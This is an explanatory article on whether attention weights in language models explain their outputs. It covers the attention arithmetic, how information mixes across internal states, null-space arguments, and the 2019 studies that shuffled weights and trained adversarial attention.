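# What attention weights can tell us when a model's internal states are hard to interpret

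## What are attention weights, and why are they read as explanations?

Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that a language model computes as it processes a text. Each weight is the share that one position in the text contributes when the model gathers information for another position. Researchers often display the weights as a heat map, with darker shading on words that received more weight, and many people have read these maps as explanations of why a model produced its answer. But the weights apply to the model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers that blend information from many words and that researchers can only partly interpret. The map therefore shows how much the model drew from each position, but much less about what information it drew.

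### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works with text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks a next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all such models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation.

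The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned in training. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which copies information between positions, and a feedforward network, which transforms the list at each position separately. The list at one position after a given layer is an internal state. In the 2017 model, a state held 512 numbers, and the reading and writing halves had six layers each. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a model from July 2026 whose parameters anyone can download, has 93 layers and states of 7,168 numbers.

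Neither part of a layer overwrites the state. Each computes an update and adds it:

state after attention = state before + output of the attention block

state after the layer = state after attention + output of the feedforward network

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's embedding plus everything that earlier layers have written at that position, and later layers have no other access to what the earlier ones computed. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because that multiplication is linear, the score of a candidate next token is also a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each feedforward network and one for the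 embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this decomposition in full in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

In Kimi K3, the state is a weighted combination of earlier outputs rather than a plain sum. Before each attention block or feedforward network, the model compares the embedding, the summaries of completed groups of layers and the running total of the current group, and weights them selectively. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the number of these vectors as nine or fewer.

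### One attention head, step by step

An attention block contains several heads, which run side by side and add their outputs to the residual stream independently. To update one position, a head does the following:

1. It multiplies states by three learned matrices. The first product is the query (what to match), the second the key (what to match against) and the third the value (what to pass on).
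2. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at every position up to and including the current one: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides each dot product by the square root of the key's length. The outcome is the attention score.
3. It applies the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total. These are the attention weights. They are all positive and sum to 1.
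4. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products.
5. It multiplies that sum by a fourth learned matrix, which brings it to the width of the residual stream, and adds the result there.

Vaswani and colleagues write steps 2 to 4 for all positions at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and dₖ is the length of a key. Dividing by √dₖ helps training. Dot products of long lists tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where its gradient is almost zero. A model that predicts the next token must not use later ones, so the head sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of 0.

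This example uses illustrative numbers for one attention head at the third position of the three-token text "The film dragged". Each key has four entries, so the divisor is √4 = 2. The query at "dragged" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Position | Key | Query · key | Score | e^score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (4, 0) | (0.36, 0) |
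| film | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (2, 2) | (1.33, 1.33) |
| dragged | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.49) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The last column adds up to (1.69, 1.82), which the head passes on to step 5. A heat map of this head would show "film" in the darkest shade.

Raising the score at one position lowers the weights on all the others. If the key at "The" changed so that its score rose, the weight on "film" would fall, even though nothing about "film" had changed. The values don't affect the weights. Elhage and colleagues build much of their framework on this separation. The query and key matrices determine which positions a head draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it moves from them.

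### From word alignments to heat maps

Attention is older than the transformer. In 2014, neural translation systems relied on recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a state as they go. One network compressed the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector and a second wrote the translation from it, but quality dropped sharply on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one state for every source word instead. Their system translated English into French. Before producing each French word, it scored every English word's state against the current state of the second network, turned the scores into weights with a softmax, and used the weighted sum of the English states to help predict the word. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU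 score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 17.8 to 26.8.

The weights were also easy to visualize. Bahdanau and colleagues drew a grid with the English words along one side and the French words along the other, and shaded each cell by its weight. The result looked like a word alignment, a table that shows which source word each translated word came from. When the system turned "European Economic Area" into "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", the weight for "économique" on "Economic", and the weight for "européenne" on "European". For the article in "l'homme", the weight covered both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the French article depends on the noun. Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that the grid shows which source positions "were considered more important" for each target word. Anyone who knows both languages can check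 such a grid against a correct alignment, but no correct alignment exists for a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative.

Researchers read attention weights as explanations in those tasks anyway. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that, as a side benefit, their design "could yield more interpretable models". In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace cited half a dozen papers that claimed attention makes models interpretable, and admitted that one of the pair had made the claim himself. They also quoted a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues, which called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace's own example is a heat map over a scathing film review, with the shading concentrated on "waste" in "what a waste of time". A reader is tempted to conclude that this word produced the negative verdict.

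The maps convinced people for understandable reasons. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out that the weights form an explicit map from token to token, whereas the states of a recurrent network had been opaque. They also note that early studies of transformers found heads whose patterns matched grammar, for instance by linking a verb to its object. They add that researchers rarely stated their assumption that a token with a high weight must have mattered.

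### One attention layer, or thousands of heads

"Attention" refers to two different designs, and Jain and Wallace mainly tested the earlier one. In that design, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces one state per token. A single attention step weights those states, and a final layer makes its prediction from the weighted sum, so the text can influence the prediction only through this sum. Film reviews in their main collection averaged 179 tokens, so a typical review has about 179 weights.

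A transformer repeats the operation in every layer, with many heads each time. The 2017 translation model had 18 attention blocks of eight heads, or 144 heads. Kimi K3 has 96 heads per layer, but 69 of its layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory of the text and has no softmax over positions. The other 24 layers have ordinary attention weights, from 2,304 heads. For a text of 179 tokens, each of those heads produces 16,110 weights, because every position can draw on itself and all earlier ones, which makes about 37 million weights in total. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka finds layers of the same general kind as Kimi Delta Attention in 23 of 138 entries in a gallery of open-weight models. Only one entry has no attention between the positions of a text at all.

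The distance between a transformer's attention weights and its output is a bigger problem than the number of weights. In the early recurrent design, a weight is one step from the output. In a transformer, a weight in the tenth layer scales what one head adds to one state. Later layers read that state alongside many others, and the residual stream carries much of the information past the head unchanged. A result about attention in recurrent models, favourable or not, therefore needs to be retested before anyone applies it to a current system. Some researchers have stayed with the older design for this reason. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, a 2025 paper, uses recurrent encoders because preliminary experiments on transformers similar to BERT, Google's 2018 language model, showed "little hope" of finding a single layer or head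 whose weights people would find convincing.

### Importance, faithfulness and plausibility

What people want from a heat map is input importance: for a single output, a score for each input token that states how much the token contributed to it. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, note that some methods also give the score a sign, positive for tokens that pushed the prediction up and negative for tokens that pushed it down. The simplest way to get such a score is to delete the token and run the model again:

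importance of token i = P(output given the full text) − P(output given the text without token i)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.99 probability of being negative, but only 0.60 without the word "waste". By this measure, the importance of "waste" is the difference, 0.39. Gradient methods instead measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the token's embedding. Ferrando and colleagues report that popular methods disagree, so a claim about importance should include the measure used.

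Attention weights resemble importance scores only superficially, in that both give one number per position. Each weight comes from a single head, which computes it before the model produces its output. The weights also cannot be negative, so they don't show whether a word counted for or against the answer.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They give the example of a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge unknowingly relies on reasoning that the model never used, which they suggest may be the worst case.

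They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who used it would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. So neither human approval nor better human performance can establish faithfulness. Likewise, the 2014 alignment grids' agreement with a bilingual reader's judgement is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

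Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies the model, so some input will always expose a gap between the two. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than demand perfect faithfulness. They treat a heat map as a set of claims about which parts of the input were relevant. Such claims can be tested by erasing the words with the highest scores and seeing whether the output changes.

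The claim to test about attention is that a high weight on a position means the word there mattered to the output. This can be false because the state at that position has usually mixed in information from other words by the time a head uses it. Researchers have also disputed since 2019 whether the output depends on the weights in the way a heat map of them suggests.

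## What does an attention weight point at?

A heat map puts its shading on words, but the attention head behind it reads the internal states at the words' positions. Anyone who concludes from a dark cell that a word mattered has taken three steps:

1. From the weight to the state: the head gave the value at this position a large share of its weighted sum.
2. From the state to the word: the state at this position stands for the word at this position.
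3. From the state to the output: what the head drew from this state affected what the model produced.

Attention weights indicate which states a head draws on, because the head multiplies each state's value by its weight and adds up the results, although a large weight on a value close to zero adds very little. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) tested this on BERT in *Telling BERT's Full Story*. They measured how strongly each head's output responded to a small change in each state it had read, converted the responses into shares, and compared those shares with the attention weights. The correlation was above 0.85 in 90% of the heads.

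Reading attention to a state as attention to the word at that position assumes that the state still mainly represents that word. This is safe in the first layer, where each state is still the embedding of its own token. From the second layer on, a state has usually taken in information from other positions. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) lists more than a dozen papers that make the assumption without defending it, including the one by Vaswani and colleagues. Some draw lines between words when the attention runs between states. Others add up the attention that one position receives across layers, although that position may hold a different mixture of information in each layer.

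*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which uses attention to trace how language models reason, still makes the assumption. It states that a weight "directly quantifies the proportion of information token i retrieves from token j". That is roughly right for the states at positions i and j, but it doesn't follow that it is right for the tokens themselves.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) responded to work on sparse attention, which sets most weights to exactly zero so that a few positions stand out. Even weights that look easy to read fall on internal states. If those states may not be interpretable, Meister and colleagues asked, "can we actually deduce anything from 'interpretable' attention weights?" In their experiments, sparsity did not improve interpretability.

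### A worked example: "not good"

Suppose that a classifier reads a review ending in "not good", and that one head in a later layer puts a weight of 0.1 on "not" and 0.9 on "good". Earlier layers have already mixed the two words. The state at "not" is 0.9 "not" and 0.1 "good", and the state at "good" is 0.6 "not" and 0.4 "good". Multiplying each weight by the make-up of its state shows where the head's information came from:

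| Position | Weight | "not" in the state | "good" in the state | Weight × "not" | Weight × "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.63 | 0.37 |

On the heat map, "good" gets 90% of the attention, but 63% of what the head collected came originally from the word "not". Someone who sees this map next to a negative verdict might well conclude that the model didn't use the negation and got the answer right by luck. Pascual and colleagues describe the same temptation to misread a hate-speech classifier that attends mostly to neutral words.

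The example needs a model that reads in both directions, because the state at "not" includes information from the later word "good". In a left-to-right model, the state at "not" would contain information only from "not", but the result would barely change, with "not" supplying 64%.

The arithmetic leaves a good deal out. Feedforward networks and normalisation transform states in nonlinear ways, so real states are not weighted averages of words. The state at "good", for example, might hold something like "negative judgement", which can't be divided into percentages of the two words.

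Later layers may not preserve the proportions of a blend either. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 received a weighted average of three token embeddings in place of one token. Across 325 different proportions, the models almost always responded nearly as if they had received just one of the three tokens, switching abruptly from one to another as the proportions changed. Untrained copies of the models preserved the proportions better. The experiment doesn't measure the mixing that attention does, because it blended embeddings at the input, whereas attention blends states inside the model. But it is a good reason not to assume that a 60/40 blend still acts like one several layers later.

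The toy example also assumes that the head passes on the whole state, but the value matrix keeps only some of the state's information. A head could read a state that holds mostly information about "not" and pass on only the information about "good", in which case the heat map would be right.

### Measurements of mixing

Meister and colleagues measured how many input tokens influence a single state. They computed how strongly the size of the state responds to a tiny change in each token's embedding, and scaled the responses so that they sum to 1. They then took the normalised entropy of these shares:

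H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

Here pᵢ is token i's share of the influence and n is the number of tokens. The result is 0 if one token has all the influence and 1 if all tokens have equal influence.

They trained two kinds of model on three classification tasks. One was a bidirectional LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and the other was a small transformer with two layers and one head per layer. IMDb and SST are collections of film reviews that the models sort into positive and negative, and 20News is a topic classification task. With ordinary softmax attention, the mean entropies were:

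| Model | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Transformer | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

Meister and colleagues conclude that the relationship between states and tokens is far from one-to-one, which seems right. For a review of 179 tokens, the average length in IMDb, an entropy of 0.71 could mean that influence is spread evenly over about 40 tokens, or that one token holds 42% of it and the other 178 share the rest equally. So a high entropy rules out a state that depends on one word alone, but the state's own word may still have the most influence.

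A second result from the same paper bears more directly on heat maps. Meister and colleagues ranked the positions by attention weight, then compared that ranking with rankings of the states and the input tokens by their importance to the output. For the recurrent model on IMDb, the rank correlation was 0.77 with the states and only 0.36 with the tokens, so the weights were a decent guide to which states mattered but a much weaker guide to which tokens did.

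The transformer's results are less clear. Its correlations were 0.76 for states and 0.67 for tokens when importance was measured with gradients, but only 0.10 and 0.20 when it was measured by deletion.

Brunner and colleagues asked how much of a state comes from its own token. They used the 12-layer version of BERT and 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, averaging 58 tokens each. Their method, Hidden Token Attribution, also uses gradients. It measures how strongly a state responds to each input embedding and converts the responses to shares.

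| After layer | Median share of the state's own token | States where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By the last layer, about nine tenths of the influence on a typical state comes from tokens other than the one at its own position. That token still contributes far more than average, since an even split among 58 tokens would give each 1.7%, and it remains the largest single contributor in seven states out of ten. Most of the remaining influence comes from close neighbours, so a heat map of a late layer will often highlight the wrong word but roughly the right part of the text.

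Mixing can also distort our overall view of what a head does. Pascual and colleagues averaged the attention patterns of BERT's heads and found that early layers attend mostly to preceding positions and later layers mostly to following ones. When they traced each head's output back to the input tokens, they found that after about the fourth layer the sources were spread much more evenly between preceding and following tokens, because the states at the following positions already contained information from the text before them. A researcher who looked only at the weights would have concluded that the later heads collect information about what comes next.

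### Mixing in larger and newer models

BERT processes text in both directions, while current language models process it from left to right. The evidence on current models is more scattered, and nobody seems to have repeated the layer-by-layer count of own-token shares on a frontier model.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits the states of GPT-2 Medium into the original token embedding and everything the context has added. The two parts point in partly opposite directions (their cosine is about −0.35, where −1 is exactly opposite). The paper interprets this as evidence that context actively overwrites the token's identity.

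Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, point out that a standard model uses a token's identity only once, to look up its embedding. They gave a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model pairs of sentences that differed in one token, such as "1847" and "1851", or "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen". The states at the differing tokens stayed very close together through most of the layers and separated only near the end. For number tokens, they remained close even in the final layer. When a heat map highlights "1847" in a model like this, the attention head may have received little information that distinguishes it from "1851". Similar tokens start with similar embeddings, so mixing isn't the only cause of this closeness.

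Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, appear to show the opposite. They proved that, under standard assumptions about training, two different prompts almost surely never produce the same state at the last token. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts on six models and found no collisions. Their algorithm exactly recovered all 100 test prompts from the states at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small.

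The two findings are compatible, because states can be very close without being identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance Nikolaou and colleagues found in the first layer was 0.001. A difference of that size is mathematically enough to identify a prompt, but a later head may not use it.

The theorem also makes it harder to tie a state to its own word. The last state in a prompt identifies the first word as surely as the last, so recovering a word from a state is no evidence that the state stands for that word rather than any other. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) applies this by scoring each token on how accurately a model can rebuild the preceding text from that token's states. The paper focuses particularly on punctuation, which it treats as a kind of memory for context, so a large weight on a comma may have very little to do with the comma itself.

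### Two senses of "uninterpretable"

Meister and colleagues ask what follows if states are not interpretable, which can mean two things. A state may mix many words, so that no single word can stand for it, or its content may have no known description in human terms, whichever words it came from. Their entropy measures only how much a state mixes words.

A state can have either problem without the other. A left-to-right model never draws on later tokens, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes, so the state at the first position depends on only one token in every layer and doesn't mix information from several. But after dozens of feedforward networks have processed it, that state is still a list of several thousand numbers that researchers can only partly describe.

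*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the reverse case. The researchers gave models four-word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share no words but both have the form ABBA. Using one vocabulary, they trained a classifier to recognise the form from what a layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other vocabulary. It worked best in the middle layers, where a classifier that tried to recover the visible token did worse. The information in those layers came from several words and belonged to no single one, but it could still be described simply as the pattern ABBA.

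Mixing causes a heat map to shade the wrong word. Undescribed content is a problem even when the right word is shaded, because the reader still doesn't know what the head took from it. For "good", that could be its positive meaning, its part of speech or its place at the end of a phrase. Tracing information back to the input can correct misplaced shading, but it can't show what the head took from the word.

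In practice, the problems often occur together. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the residual stream a "harder-to-interpret mixture" of information from every earlier part of the model, and instead applies its interpretation tools to the separate contributions of attention blocks and feedforward networks.

### How much of the token survives?

The best argument for reading states as words starts from the residual connection. An attention block adds to a state rather than overwriting it, so the old state remains part of the new one.

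Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, calculated how much difference this makes. They split the output of each attention block in BERT exactly into one vector per input position. Then they compared the length of the part that came from other positions with the length of the part that came from the state's own position. The average share of context depends heavily on how much of the block the calculation includes:

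| Included in the calculation | Share from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Weights and values | 85.2% |
| Weights, values and residual connection | 22.3% |
| All of these and layer normalisation | 18.8% |

Each layer of BERT keeps more than four fifths of a state when we measure the whole block, but seems to replace almost all of it when we look only at the attention weights. The larger version of BERT mixes even less, at 15% per block.

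Results from Brunner and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained a linear map from BERT's states back to the input embeddings, then picked the closest match among the tokens of the same example. Even in the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time. The target embeddings included position, which may have helped, although earlier work had found that BERT discards much of its positional information after the third layer. The same technique could also partly recover neighbouring tokens, but much less reliably.

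There are signs that newer models also limit how much their states mix. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that changing one word of Gemma 7B's input, from "greatest" to "best", disturbed the other states far more when the researchers removed the special token at the start of the text. Heads normally put much of their weight on that token and take little information from it, which slows the mixing.

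Treating a state as its word is therefore more reasonable than it looks from the raw weights, but the 18.8% is for one attention block, and BERT has twelve. If each block kept 81.2% of the previous state and nothing of the original token came back by another route, about 8% would be left at the end, close to the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues measured. The agreement is partly luck, since the same calculation gives 81% after one layer, where they measured 30.6%. Kobayashi and colleagues object that gradients ignore the size of the input vectors, but their own calculation leaves out the feedforward networks. The original token's exact share of a deep state depends on the method, but neither result supports treating that state as the word.

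BERT is also a favourable case because its training rewards preserving the input, as Kobayashi and colleagues observe. BERT learns to fill in hidden words and correct wrong ones, and for most tokens the right answer is the word already there. A left-to-right model learns to predict the next token, so keeping the current one in its final states is less useful.

The strongest recent support for the defence comes from work on values, the information that heads pass on. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in which the values in the last third of the layers came from the token alone, without context. In a 12-layer model, the prediction error fell slightly, from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte, and adding the context back did not reduce it further. A related change, reusing the first layer's values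 in all 12 layers, raised the error to 0.872, so the earlier layers do need context in their values.

This shows that deep layers can work without mixed values, but not that they do so in ordinary models, where nothing prevents a value from carrying context. In the models He and colleagues built, a weight in the last third of the layers does point at a word, because the head can pass on only information about the token at that position. The size of the weight still depends on the surrounding text, because the queries and keys come from mixed states.

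## Can the weights change without changing the answer?

If a heat map of attention weights explains a model's answer, changing the weights should change the answer. In 2019, two groups of researchers tested this on trained text classifiers and found that they could often move or delete much of the weight without changing the answer. A third group replied that the experiments were not a fair test of attention. Most of the models in the dispute used the early recurrent design with its single attention step, which should be the easiest case for reading weights as explanations.

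### Do the weights agree with other measures?

Before changing any weights, Jain and Wallace checked whether the weights rank words in the same order as two more direct measures of importance, gradients and leave-one-out (deleting one word at a time). They tested models on seven two-way classification tasks, such as sorting film reviews or detecting a diabetes diagnosis in hospital records, as well as on question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

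The models used different encoders, which turn words into states. One was a bidirectional recurrent network, whose states can mix information from the whole text. Another, the averaging encoder, computed each state from a single word's embedding, so it didn't combine information from different words before the attention step.

To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of words and subtracts the share that the rankings put in opposite order from the share that they put in the same order. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The ranges below cover the two classes of each classification task:

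| Task | Recurrent encoder, gradients | Recurrent encoder, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20News) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

For film reviews, a tau of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank a little over two thirds of all word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. With the averaging encoder, the share is more than four fifths. Jain and Wallace suspected that the mixing done by the recurrent network lowers the agreement. The difference between the encoders supports this, and is arguably more informative than the low numbers.

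They admitted that a long tail of irrelevant words could lower tau. But the same noise should also lower the tau between gradients and leave-one-out, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the tau between either measure and attention.

### Moving and deleting weights

Jain and Wallace then kept every state in the trained models fixed and changed only the weights. In one test they shuffled the weights among the positions 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. For the review that complains of "what a waste of time", the model originally gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive, and the median change was 0.006. Shuffling also made little difference in many texts where one word had held a large share of the weight.

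Jain and Wallace also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In the same review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

Diabetes detection was an exception. Shuffling a model's attention weights often changed the prediction considerably, and the search found only alternatives fairly similar to the original weights. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis, so the model needs the states at those positions.

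Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, instead set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. This test is less demanding than the comparison with words, because it only checks whether a weight reflects the importance of the state it applies to. Their models assigned topics to Yahoo Answers questions and predicted the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Each task had five or ten classes.

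Some of their models attend to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Deleting the highest weight in these models flipped the decision in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, though it nearly always affected the output more than deleting a random weight. Redundancy partly explains why so few decisions flipped, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

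Serrano and Smith then deleted weights one after another, starting with the largest, until the decision flipped. If a ranking puts the most important states first, few deletions should be enough. They also deleted weights in the order of a gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order flipped the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Recurrent models that attended to single words often kept their decision until a large fraction of several hundred weights had been deleted.

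How much the encoder mixed words together mattered here too. Decisions flipped much sooner when it mixed each word with only its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still when there was no encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention weights ranked the states about as well as gradients did, or better. A recurrent network seems to spread the evidence over so many states that no small group is indispensable.

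### Why many weightings give one output

Arithmetic alone shows that different attention weights can give the same output. An attention head outputs the weighted sum α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ, where αᵢ is the weight on position i and vᵢ is the value there. If the values at three positions are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give an output of 2. A heat map of the first set of weights would shade only the middle word, and a heat map of the second would shade only its neighbours, but the rest of the model would receive the same output from the head in both cases.

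To see how general this is, change each weight by some amount δᵢ. The output stays the same and the weights still sum to 1 if:

δ₁v₁ + … + δₙvₙ = 0

δ₁ + … + δₙ = 0

If each value is a list of d numbers, the upper line stands for d equations and the lower line adds one more, giving d + 1 equations in n unknowns. At least n − d − 1 independent changes satisfy all of them, so whenever a text has more than d + 1 positions, some changes to the weights cancel out. Mathematicians call the set of such changes a null space. In the example, n is 3 and d is 1, and only multiples of (1, −2, 1) cancel out.

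Weights also have to stay non-negative, but this doesn't make them unique. A softmax gives every position a weight above zero, so any change that leaves the output the same can be made small enough to keep all the weights positive. Brunner and colleagues worked this out for transformers. Each value vector in a BERT head has 64 numbers, so for a text of 179 tokens, at least 114 independent changes to the weights leave the head's output the same. For texts shorter than 64 tokens, they found none.

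The weights can vary even more freely in a two-way classifier with one attention step. Its prediction depends on a single number, the weighted sum of one score per state, so d is effectively 1. For a review of 179 tokens, the weights can then change in 177 independent ways without changing the prediction. If mixing has also made the states' scores similar, almost any weighting will give roughly the same prediction, which fits the results of the shuffling test.

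The null-space argument proves that nobody can work out the weights from the output alone once a text is long enough, but the other weights that give the same output may be very similar. If the values are again 1, 2 and 3, but the weights are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the output is 1.03. Any other valid weights with that output must keep the first weight between 0.97 and 0.985, so every possible heat map would look almost the same. How much the weights can vary on real texts has to be measured, and the search by Jain and Wallace was a way to do that.

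Even if different weights could have produced the same output, we still know which weights the model used, because the program computes them and can print them. Similarly, two friends could split a $4 bill evenly or pay $1 and $3, but their receipts would show who paid what. The argument does mean that part of the pattern on a heat map may have had no effect on the head's output.

Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting that part, but the result can include negative numbers and may not sum to 1. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) devised a version whose weights always sum to 1 and, they claim, are never negative. But in the example above, their method turns the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) into roughly (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). Their corrected weights are unique for a given output, but we can't always read them as shares.

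### Could a trained model produce the other weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the tests that changed the weights. A model computes its attention weights from its states, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights after that computation, separately for each text, so they never showed that any model would produce the alternatives. It is also unsurprising that a search on a single text finds alternatives, since 179 weights feed into one number.

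Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a heat map can be an explanation without being the only one, so a second heat map that goes with the same prediction doesn't make the first one false. In *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), a joint talk about the dispute, Jain replies that several valid causes may exist, but asks whether the weights show which one the model used.

To find out whether the tasks needed attention at all, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained recurrent models with all weights fixed to be equal and scored them by F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. With equal weights, F1 fell only slightly on business versus world news, from 0.964 to 0.960, and on hockey versus baseball, from 0.942 to 0.934. It fell more on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706. They set both news tasks aside, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The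 lowest correlations in the table above therefore come from a task, hockey versus baseball, on which the model hardly needed attention.

They then trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. On the one-sentence reviews of SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. On hospital records without a diabetes diagnosis, they varied so much that the alternative weights from the 2019 search looked less remarkable. That variation weakens the case against attention, but it is also a problem for heat maps. Someone who retrained the same classifier could get a different explanation for the same prediction, and would not know whether the new model worked differently.

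In their fairest test, they trained a second model, an adversary, to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. The adversary had to use one set of parameters for every text. They measured the distance between two sets of attention weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. On IMDb, an adversary reached an average distance of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original. A model trained only to match the predictions differed from the original by just 0.043. On the diabetes task, an adversary at a distance of 0.646 had an F1 of only 0.690, worse than the model with equal weights.

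Trained models can produce very different attention weights for the same answers, at least on some tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede this, but they say the search on single texts made it look much easier than it is. Their results also suggest that the weights are harder to change when the task depends on attention.

Finally, they asked whether the learned weights carry any information about words. They trained a simple model that processes each word without its context, and made it combine the words using weights from elsewhere. These are its F1 scores:

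| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself. The recurrent model's weights must therefore fall on words that are useful for the task, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention learns something meaningful about words during ordinary training. The adversary's weights worked just as well only on the Anaemia task, where they had stayed closer to the original ones.

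This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. A word can help a different model predict the label even if the recurrent model didn't rely on it. The IMDb results even count against faithfulness. The adversary's weights helped the simple model less than equal weights did, yet the adversary itself scored 0.905 with them. Its states must have supplied information that the weighted words themselves did not, most likely because each state mixed in information from other words.

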